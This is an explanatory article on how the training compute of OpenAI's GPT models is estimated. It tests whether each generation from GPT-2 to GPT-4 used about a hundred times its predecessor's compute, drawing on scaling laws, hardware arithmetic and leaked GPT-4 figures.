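# Training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-6 and the hundredfold-per-generation convention

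## How training compute is counted and compared

GPT is OpenAI's series of large language models, and training compute is the total arithmetic used to train one. For some years, people who followed the field took each new number in the series to mean about a hundred times as much training compute as the last. According to Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, the two generations from GPT-1 to GPT-3 took two years, while the single generation from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took two years and nine months.

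The hundredfold convention is the rule of thumb that a whole GPT number means about 100 times more training compute, and half a number about 10 times more. A footnote in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes the whole-number part of the rule as OpenAI's past practice, with GPT-5 as the exception. Many of the compute figures in circulation come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of more than 3,700 AI models. Most figures for the GPT models are outside estimates of this kind.

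### The terms

A language model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, from millions in early models to more than a trillion in some later ones. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). OpenAI's older papers often give training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

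Training has two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces the base model. Post-training is everything after that, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is trained to favor those that score highly. According to Epoch AI, most developers until recently used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, so pretraining compute was a good approximation of the total. That approximation became unreliable after September 2024, when new methods for training reasoning models made large amounts of post-training worthwhile.

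The compute calculation also depends on whether a model is dense or a mixture of experts. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters, and they can be a small part of the total.

### Counting operations

There are two main ways to estimate training compute. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* follows a 2018 analysis by Amodei and Hernandez at OpenAI in using both. One works from the model and its data:

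training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) shows where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error. The backward pass takes about four operations per parameter because, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, each layer has to do two calculations of roughly the forward pass's size. One gives the effect of the layer's own parameters on the error, and the other gives the effect of the layer's inputs, which the layer below needs to work out its own changes. Together, the two passes take about six operations per parameter for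 each token.

The formula leaves out some computation, chiefly the part that grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once, but this makes little difference to the total. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared the formula with a fuller count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The fuller count was between 1% lower and 10% higher. If a developer runs the same text through the model more than once during training, every pass counts toward the total.

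### Counting chip-time

The other way works from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × seconds × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for a chip that is never idle. In practice, chips are often idle until data arrives from memory or results arrive from other chips, and the work rarely divides evenly among thousands of them. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Epoch AI's database documentation, *Estimation*, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

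Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because the model has to generate long answers before it can learn from them, and generating text is an inefficient use of the chips. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15–35% utilization for pretraining on Nvidia's H800 chip. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5–20% in the body of the article and 1–10% in its appendix, which suggests how little outsiders know about this number. A month of chip-time in post-training may therefore involve far fewer FLOP than a month of pretraining on the same machines.

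The two methods give the same total in a simple hypothetical case. Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. Counting operations gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The developer uses 100 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for 300,000 seconds (about three and a half days) at 40% utilisation. Counting chip-time gives 100 × 10¹⁵ × 300,000 × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

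An outsider who knew the chips and the dates but not the utilisation would have to guess it. A guess of 30% would give 0.9 × 10²², and 50% would give 1.5 × 10²². Mistakes about the model can cause larger errors. If this had been a mixture-of-experts model with 50 billion total parameters and 10 billion active, the true figure would still be 1.2 × 10²², but using the total in the formula would give a figure five times too high.

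Epoch AI prefers to count operations, because estimating compute from hardware usually requires a guess at utilisation. But when developers keep a model's design secret, reports about chips and training time may be the only information available.

Estimates based on hardware also depend on the number format the chip uses. Shorter formats are faster but less precise. For the H800, Denain and Wu use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, so guessing the wrong format changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.5. The error can be larger with older chips. For MedBERT, a medical language model, Epoch AI notes that the unreported format and chip settings could change the estimate fourfold.

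Even accurate compute counts are not fully comparable, because Epoch AI counts every operation as one FLOP whatever its precision. Before 2019 most developers trained with 32-bit numbers, so comparing one of those models with a recent one trained in 8-bit arithmetic treats more precise and less precise operations as equal. Part of the growth in computing speed between chip generations also comes from lower-precision operations.

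### What the figure leaves out

Training compute usually means only the compute used in the final training run, which produced the released model. It excludes smaller earlier experiments, failed runs, and models the developer trained but never released.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run (a 90% interval), based on models from the GPT-3 period. Newer figures from Denain and Wu suggest that an even larger share of compute is used outside final runs. Final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%.

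The two results are closer than they look. Cottier and colleagues looked at what one model needed, while Denain and Wu divided by a company's whole research budget, including basic research. The second comparison is also in dollars, and a dollar tends to buy fewer FLOP in experiments than in final runs because experiments run at lower utilisation. Still, the size of the final run is clearly a poor guide to the total effort behind a model, and it could grow a hundredfold between two generations while the total grew by a different factor.

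Synthetic data makes it harder to decide which compute counts toward a model's training. A developer can use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and Erdil points out that this puts more compute into each training token without making the smaller model bigger. If a run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses text from a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the usual count is 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI leaves open whether the larger model's training compute should be included in the smaller one's total. If two GPT models drew on older models to different degrees, the ratio of compute between their final runs would not reflect that difference.

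### Why ratios are the natural unit

The effect of added compute depends on how many times it multiplies the total. Another 10²² FLOP would nearly double the training compute of the invented model above but would hardly matter for a run a thousand times larger. The evidence for this comes from scaling laws, which are empirical formulas that predict a model's loss from its scale. Loss is the average error of a model's next-token predictions on text outside its training data, so lower is better.

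Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of many sizes and found that the loss L depends on the training compute C roughly as

L = (K / C)^0.050

provided the developer divides the compute well between model size and data. K is a constant. In a comparison of two models on the same curve K drops out, and the ratio of their losses depends only on the ratio of their compute. Ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. A hundred times more multiplies it by 0.79, a fall of 21%. The starting point makes no difference. Kaplan and colleagues add that the value of K depends on how one cuts text into tokens and has no deeper meaning, which is one more reason to look at the ratio rather than at the level.

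With an exponent of only 0.050, developers need large multiplications of compute for modest reductions in loss. Doubling compute lowers loss by a little over 3%. The small exponent also explains why people describe growth in compute as a multiple per year. Epoch AI, for instance, estimated that the training compute of notable models grew 4–5 times a year from 2010 to May 2024. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about three years.

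In the same paper, Kaplan and colleagues found that as compute (C) increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27. A hundredfold increase in compute would therefore go into a model about 29 times larger, trained on about 3.5 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind superseded this advice after training over 400 models. They concluded that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, so a hundredfold increase would go into about ten times more parameters and ten times more tokens.

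Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule, which usually lowers the size of each adjustment to the parameters as training proceeds. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for all their runs, however short. When they read off the loss partway through a run, models trained on little data looked worse than they would have with a schedule matched to that amount of data. This contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Most of Kaplan's runs were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

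Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice by training a large model, Chinchilla, with roughly the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that other groups have since reproduced the finding that parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate, though the best balance shifts with the quality of the data.

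Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many developers now deliberately go far beyond it, because a small model trained for longer takes less compute to run. Parameter counts are therefore a poor substitute for compute. Gopher, for example, had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but used about the same amount of training compute. A model trained far past the 20-token mark also reaches a somewhat higher loss than a larger model trained on fewer tokens with the same compute, so it does not sit exactly on the compute-optimal curve.

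The simple law cannot hold forever either. Some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable, so no model will reach zero loss, and Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten. The equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has a floor of 1.69:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For Chinchilla it gives a loss of about 1.94, or 0.25 above the floor. Ten times more parameters and ten times more tokens, a hundredfold increase in compute, would bring the loss to about 1.81. That is a fall of only 6% in the whole loss, but it halves the distance to the floor, and the next hundredfold would roughly halve it again. So the constant proportion survives for the part of the loss that training can remove. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, treats such laws as local descriptions,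 since different experimental settings give different slopes. None of them directly predicts what a model with a given loss will be able to do.

### How errors carry into a ratio

A ratio combines the errors of two estimates. Suppose each estimate could be off by up to a factor of 2 in either direction. If the newer model's figure is twice the true value and the older model's is half, the ratio is four times too high, and a true hundredfold step looks like 400. If the errors are reversed, it looks like 25. Those are the worst cases; independent errors partly offset each other, and the combined uncertainty is then closer to a factor of 2.7.

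Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades, each with a 90% interval. The last column below shows how uncertain an estimated ratio of 100 between two models of the same grade would be, if the errors are independent and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale around the estimate.

| Grade | One estimate is good to a factor of | A ratio of 100 could be |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | about 20 to 500 |
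| Likely | 10 | about 4 to 2,600 |
| Speculative | 31 | about 0.8 to 13,000 |

The documentation labels a compute estimate "Confident" when the developer discloses the compute, the model size and the amount of data, or when utilisation is the only missing detail. It uses "Speculative" for estimates that rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported details, and gives GPT-4 as its example. Estimates for two models with undisclosed training details could therefore hardly confirm or refute a hundredfold increase in compute between them.

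However, each grade covers compute, parameters and data together and is set by whichever is least certain, so the compute estimate alone may deserve a better grade. In a separate list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI calls its GPT-4 estimate "low-precision" and reserves "speculative" for weaker estimates.

When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from test scores. It fits curves to models with known compute, then finds the amount that would match the undisclosed model's scores. When Epoch AI checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. It does not apply the method to reasoning models, because they use extra compute while answering and so score higher than their training alone would suggest.

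Some errors cancel in a comparison of two training runs. If an estimator assumes 40% utilisation for both runs and both reached 30%, each total is a third too high but the ratio is still right. The small amounts of computation that the factor of 6 ignores also cancel. Errors that affect only one run distort the ratio. Examples include using the wrong number format for the newer chips, or comparing a leaked parameter count for one model with a published count for the other.

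## The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI released its first GPT model, now usually called GPT-1, in 2018. It had 117 million parameters and was trained on a few thousand books, about 5 GB of text. OpenAI published a training compute figure of 0.96 petaflop/s-days, or about 8.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. It calculated this from 8 GPUs (graphics processors, the usual chips for this work) running for 30 days at 33% utilisation, each with a peak speed of 12 × 10¹² FLOP/s. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. The estimates of its training compute discussed below range from about 0.6 × 10²¹ to 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 7 to 52 times GPT-1's total, so even the highest is only about half of a hundredfold increase.

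### GPT-3's compute

The figure for GPT-3 is much firmer, because OpenAI published everything the calculation needs. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, list the training compute of GPT-3 and its smaller versions in an appendix. For the full model they give 174.6 billion parameters, 300 billion training tokens and a total of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 is a dense model, and the usual formula reproduces the total:

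6 × 1.746 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

The authors estimate that this formula typically omits less than 10% of the total computation, so the true figure could be up to about a tenth higher. For *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), OpenAI also supplied its own count of GPT-3's operations and measurements of the chips' speed and power draw.

Few models of any kind had used this much compute before. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, the first to pass 10²³ FLOP were DeepMind's Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017. No other model reached a similar scale until Google's chatbot Meena in 2020, followed by GPT-3 later that year.

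OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia V100 GPUs in part of a cluster that Microsoft provided. At two bytes each, the model's parameters take up 350 GB, many times the memory of a single V100. OpenAI therefore had to divide the model among many chips, putting different layers on different chips and splitting the large multiplications within each layer. This only works if the chips can exchange results quickly, which the cluster's high-bandwidth network let them do.

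Brown and colleagues do not say how many GPUs they used or how long the run took. In May 2020, the month their paper came out, Microsoft announced a supercomputer built for OpenAI with 10,000 GPUs and about 285,000 processor cores, and ranked it among the five most powerful in the world. Many people assume that GPT-3 was trained on this machine. A V100 GPU has a peak speed of about 120 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. If the run averaged 20% to 50% of that speed, GPT-3 needed roughly 60,000 to 150,000 GPU-days, which is 6 to 15 days on 10,000 GPUs or one to two and a half months on 2,000. Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, but they report that retraining the model would have cost too much.

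### GPT-2's compute

OpenAI never published a compute total for GPT-2, or the number of tokens the model processed. The announcement, OpenAI's *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, gives only the size of the dataset, which was 40 GB of text from the internet. English text takes up about four bytes per token, so this was roughly 10 billion tokens. One pass through it would have taken

6 × 1.5 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

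or about as much as the whole of GPT-1's training. The unknown is how many passes OpenAI made. It could have been a lot, since GPT-1's published compute implies about 95 passes through its 5 GB of books. For GPT-2, 95 passes would come to 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Without more information, then, the answer could be almost anywhere within a factor of 100.

Epoch AI's database has given different estimates of GPT-2's training compute over the years. An earlier estimate was about 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which corresponds to 48 passes through 10 billion tokens. A later one was about 1.9 × 10²¹, or 21 passes. At one point the database also used a figure of 3 billion tokens seen 100 times, which would come to 2.7 × 10²¹. Three billion tokens seems too few for 40 GB of text, since each token would have to average about 13 bytes, but the resulting total of 300 billion tokens is in line with the other two estimates.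 All three depend on a guess about the number of passes.

It is also possible to start from the hardware. Willison (2026) quotes an account by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who uses GPT-2 as the yardstick for nanochat, his project for training small language models cheaply. Karpathy writes that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, or one week, at a price of $8 an hour for each TPU. (TPUs are Google's own machine-learning chips.)

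Converting this to FLOP requires the speed of a TPU v3. Google rated it at 420 × 10¹² FLOP/s, but bit_user, a commenter on the Tom's Hardware forum, notes in *Google Now Offering Pods With 1,000 Cloud TPUs to the Public* that this figure appears to describe a four-chip board. If so, a single chip would perform about 105 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and 32 chips running for a week at 30–50% utilisation would perform about 0.6 × 10²¹ to 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP.

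However, Karpathy's 32 "chips" were probably 32 boards. Synced (2019) cites a report in The Register that OpenAI used 256 TPU v3 cores for $256 an hour. Karpathy's 32 units at $8 an hour each also cost $256 an hour, so both accounts seem to describe the same machines, with eight cores to a unit. A TPU v3 chip has two cores, so an eight-core unit would be a board of four chips. People were already confusing the units at the time. In *Ask HN*, sharemywin asked Hacker News what it would cost to replicate GPT-2, and one reply quoted an estimate based on 256 TPUs at $8 an hour each, followed by a correction to 32.

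If OpenAI used 32 boards, the hardware estimate is four times higher, at 2.4 × 10²¹ to 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is close to Epoch AI's figures. The evidence for the length of the run is still weak. Synced wrote in 2019 that OpenAI had not specified it, and Karpathy was working at Tesla when OpenAI trained the model.

Another estimate comes from Anthropic, an AI company whose founders include several of the researchers who led GPT-3. A footnote in its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) attributes most of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to "about a 250x increase in compute". Dividing GPT-3's total by 250 gives 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, or about 14 passes through the data. The footnote describes its compute numbers as best estimates and gives no details, so outsiders can't check whether the 250 came from OpenAI's records or from a calculation like the ones above.

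### The ratio

These are the ratios that result when each estimate is set against 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3:

| Basis for the GPT-2 figure | GPT-2 compute (10²¹ FLOP) | GPT-3 / GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier figure | 4.3 | 73 |
| 32 TPU boards for a week, 30–50% utilisation | 2.4–4.1 | 77–129 |
| 3 billion tokens seen 100 times | 2.7 | 116 |
| Epoch AI, later figure | 1.9 | 165 |
| Anthropic's ratio, worked backwards | 1.3 | 250 |
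| 32 single TPU chips for a week, 30–50% utilisation | 0.6–1.0 | 310–515 |

The ratio could therefore be anywhere from about 70 to about 500, and nearly all of that uncertainty is about GPT-2. In the hardware-based estimates, the largest uncertainty is whether "32 TPUs" means chips or boards, which changes the answer by a factor of four. Uncertainty about utilisation adds a factor of 1.7. In the data-based estimates, the uncertainty comes from the number of passes over the data.

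The GPT-3 paper contains two hints that favor the estimates in the middle of the table. First, it compares GPT-3's several thousand petaflop/s-days with "tens of petaflop/s-days" for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. If "tens" means at least 20, GPT-2 used at least 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, and GPT-3 used at most about 180 times as much compute as GPT-2. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the paper cites a chart for the comparison and the table behind that chart does not include GPT-2. The figure may instead describe a version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, which took 27.5 petaflop/s-days.

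"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes GPT-3's training method as similar to GPT-2's, but with a larger model, a larger and more varied dataset, and longer training. If longer training means more tokens, GPT-2 must have processed fewer than GPT-3's 300 billion. That would put GPT-2's compute below 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP and the ratio of GPT-3's compute to GPT-2's above about 115.

Together, the hints suggest a ratio between about 115 and 180. Epoch AI's later figure falls inside this range, as does the estimate from 32 boards if utilisation was near 30%. Anthropic's figure of 250 is above it, but dismissing that figure would be unwise because it comes from people who worked on GPT-3. GPT-3 probably used somewhat more than 100 times as much training compute as GPT-2. A ratio of exactly 100 is possible, but no evidence favours it in particular.

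### A much larger model on little more data

Almost all of the extra compute went into making the model bigger. GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Both models are dense, so the compute ratio is the ratio of parameters multiplied by the ratio of tokens processed. If the compute ratio was 165, GPT-3 processed only 1.4 times as many tokens as GPT-2, and if it was 250, GPT-3 processed 2.1 times as many. The highest ratio in the table implies 4.4 times as many tokens, and the lowest implies fewer tokens than GPT-2 processed.

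The amount of distinct text grew much more than this. OpenAI assembled about 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, most of them from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Training used less than half of the Common Crawl text, but went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and an enlarged version of GPT-2's dataset 2.9 times. In total, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 240 billion distinct tokens, compared with 10 billion or so for GPT-2, and repeated them much less.

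OpenAI put the compute into model size, following the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on GPT-3. By their exponents, the best use of a 165-fold increase in compute is to train a model about 42 times as large on about 4 times as many tokens. OpenAI favored model size even more than that, partly because GPT-2 had used so many tokens for its size. If GPT-2 made 21 passes through its data, it processed about 140 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3.

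Brown and colleagues point out that they trained "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". Their example is a comparison with RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model with 355 million parameters. The version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters is more than seven times larger, yet both took roughly 50 petaflop/s-days to train, because RoBERTa-Large processed 2 trillion tokens and the GPT-3 model only 300 billion.

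GPT-3 was too large for its compute, according to later work by Hoffmann and colleagues. At 20 tokens per parameter, 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP was enough to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on about 1 trillion tokens. Their fitted equation gives a loss of 2.00 for GPT-3 and 1.96 for this smaller model. In that equation, about four-fifths of the gap between GPT-3's loss and the floor of 1.69 comes from limited data, and one-fifth from model size. OpenAI greatly increased training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 but used it less efficiently than it could have, which no one knew in 2020.

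### What the extra compute bought

Brown and colleagues report large improvements where they compare GPT-3 directly with GPT-2. On Penn Treebank, an older collection of text used to test language models, perplexity fell from 35.8 to 20.5. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. The drop corresponds to a fall of about 16% in loss. On CoQA, which tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage in conversation, the score rose from 55 to 81.5. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-2 answered 4% correctly, while GPT-3 answered 14.6% correctly when given no examples and 29.9% when given some.

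In few-shot learning, the user gives the model a prompt containing solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new problem for it to complete. The model's parameters do not change. Before this, developers usually fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on thousands of examples for each task, so a model that could learn a task from a few dozen would be much easier to use.

GPT-3 had newer and more varied training data than GPT-2 as well as more compute, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of compute. But OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all on 300 billion tokens from the same mix of data. One of these, GPT-3 XL, has 1.3 billion parameters and took 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, so it is close to GPT-2 in size and probably in compute. The largest version took 132 times as much compute. Comparing it with GPT-3 XL comes close to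 showing the effect of a hundredfold increase in compute alone, at least when the whole increase goes into model size.

| | GPT-3 XL (1.3 billion) | GPT-3 13B | GPT-3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 2.3 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Two-digit addition, few-shot | 4.5% | 55.5% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition, few-shot | 0.6% | 8.4% | 80% |
| SuperGLUE average, few-shot | 60.0 | 66.9 | 73.2 |
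| Readers' accuracy in spotting machine-written news | 62% | 55% | 52% |

The arithmetic results changed most abruptly. The models were given 50 solved examples and had to produce the exact answer. On three-digit addition, a tenfold increase in compute raised the score from almost zero to 8.4%, and a further fourteenfold increase raised it to 80%. To test whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, its training data was searched for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems in the test. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that only 17 were found.

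On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, scores rose much more steadily, by about 7 points from XL to 13B and 6 more from there to the full model. Brown and colleagues found that the loss also fell smoothly, continuing the trend from Kaplan and colleagues' earlier experiments for another two orders of magnitude of compute with only small deviations. A steady fall in loss could therefore accompany gradual improvement on one task and a sudden jump on another, and no one could have predicted which to expect from the compute ratio alone.

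For each model in the news test, the researchers had about 80 people in the United States judge whether short articles were written by a person or by the model. Roughly half were the model's. With the full model's articles, readers did only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing. They were already struggling with the 13-billion-parameter model's articles, and the confidence intervals for the two results overlap. With accuracy this close to chance, the test had little room left to show further improvement.

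Larger models also made better use of the examples. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Presenting it as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with several solved examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 percentage points but raised the full model's by about 10, to 86.4%.

Performance on some tasks barely improved. None of the eight models could reliably spell a word backwards. When GPT-3 had to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance, and rephrasing the task did not help.

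## The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, after about seven months of testing and safety work. ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022 with an earlier model, GPT-3.5, about three months after GPT-4 was trained. The calculated growth rate of training compute depends on whether GPT-4 is dated by the end of its training or by its release.

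OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no model size, hardware, training compute or details of the dataset, citing competition and safety. GPT-4's compute therefore can't be calculated as easily as GPT-3's, and every figure for it is an outside estimate. Most of these estimates are based on a single leak.

### The leaked figures

On 10 July 2023 SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, published an article for paying subscribers about GPT-4's design. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, wrote that they gathered their information "from many sources". The details were on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin by the next day, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). The Twitter thread has since disappeared, but Thompson (2023), who runs a website about language models,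 reproduces it.

According to the thread, GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, and each token goes through two of them. Every token also uses about 55 billion shared parameters. These numbers fit together:

total parameters = 16 × 111 + 55 = 1,831 billion

active parameters = 2 × 111 + 55 = 277 billion

The thread rounds these to 1.8 trillion and 280 billion. It puts the training data at about 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats, so the usual formula gives

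6 × 2.8 × 10¹¹ × 1.3 × 10¹³ = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The thread's own figure for training compute is 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Calculating it from total instead of active parameters would have given 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, too high by a factor of more than six.

The thread also describes the hardware: about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs, running for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilisation. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Ninety days at 32% comes to

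25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 0.32 = 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

and 100 days at 36% comes to 2.4 × 10²⁵. The two methods agree closely.

### How independent the evidence is

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, even apart from both sets of numbers coming from the same leak. Engineers usually calculate utilisation from the number of operations a run needed. Dividing 2.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP (the unrounded result of the first calculation) by the peak output of 25,000 A100s gives 32% for 100 days and 36% for 90 days, which are the two ends of the leaked range. Whoever produced the figures probably calculated the utilisation from the parameters and tokens. If so, the hardware calculation had to give roughly the same total.

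The hardware figures at least show that such a run was feasible. A utilisation of 32% to 36% is ordinary for a large run, although the thread calls it "extremely low" and attributes it partly to failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model.

SemiAnalysis later lowered its A100 count from 25,000 to about 20,000 but kept the same total compute and the same training time of 90 to 100 days (Patel and Nishball, 2024, *100,000 H100 Clusters*). Reaching that total with fewer GPUs would require a utilisation of 40% to 44%. If utilisation was 32% to 36%, the total falls to between 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

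Some separate evidence supports the leaked figure for the model's size. In June 2023, before the SemiAnalysis article, George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 had eight experts of 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the machine-learning library PyTorch, replied that he "might have heard the same", The Decoder reports. Hotz's number of experts differs from the leak's, but his total of 1.76 trillion parameters is nearly the same. Nvidia also used a 1.8-trillion-parameter GPT model as an example in 2024, but the leaked figure had been public for months by then, so Nvidia may have repeated it. Hotz and SemiAnalysis could also have heard the same story from the same people.

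None of this supports the figure of 13 trillion tokens, which affects the compute estimate just as much as the active parameters do. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database, marks the dataset size as speculative because it comes secondhand from SemiAnalysis and similar sources. Thompson estimates 16 trillion tokens, which would raise the total to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An estimate from Anthropic is a better check because it predates the leak by four months. On 8 March 2023, in the same footnote that gives 250 times for the previous jump, Anthropic guessed that "another 50x increase" separated GPT-3 from the best models of 2023, which would put their compute at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic did not name the models, and GPT-4 was not released until six days later, but the company was training large models itself and had good reason to know how much compute such runs required.

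The AI company Inflection said it trained its Inflection-2.5 model with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection had reported using 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its previous, weaker model. If Inflection-2.5 used at least as much, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This bound depends on how Inflection knew GPT-4's compute, and the company may have relied on the same leak as other estimates.

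### The ratio

Epoch AI's central estimate of GPT-4's training compute is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 67 times GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³. The 90% interval in *Compute-intensive models* runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, which gives a ratio between 26 and 140. Nearly all of the uncertainty in that ratio comes from the GPT-4 estimate.

| Basis for the GPT-4 figure | GPT-4 compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | GPT-4 / GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
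| Anthropic's guess for the best models of 2023 | 1.6 | 50 |
| 20,000 chips at the leaked utilisation | 1.6–1.9 | 49–62 |
| 25,000 chips at the leaked utilisation | 1.9–2.4 | 62–77 |
| Epoch AI's central estimate | 2.1 | 67 |
| 280 billion active parameters, 13 trillion tokens | 2.2 | 70 |
| Inflection's comparison | at least 2.5 | at least 80 |
| 280 billion active parameters, 16 trillion tokens | 2.7 | 86 |

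Some higher figures are less useful. Hotz's blog post *A Really Big Computer* (2023) gives 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 25,000 A100s running for about 90 days, which would need a utilisation of 49%. He wrote this a month after the leak and does not explain the difference. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, an essay on GPT-4.5, settles on 2.5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. It gets about 2 × 10²⁵ from each of the two calculations above, but it also multiplies GPT-3's compute by 100 on the grounds that this is the usual step between generations, so its estimate can't be used to test the hundredfold convention.

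The leaked total may also omit the training GPT-4 needed to handle images. According to the thread, OpenAI trained the model on about 2 trillion further tokens for this purpose after the text-only pretraining. At 280 billion active parameters, this would add 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and raise the ratio of GPT-4's compute to GPT-3's to about 80.

GPT-4 probably used between 50 and 100 times as much training compute as GPT-3. A hundredfold increase is well within Epoch AI's interval, but most of the evidence suggests a somewhat smaller one. Patel and Wong write that OpenAI "wanted to scale 100x", so the company may have aimed for a hundredfold increase and fallen a little short.

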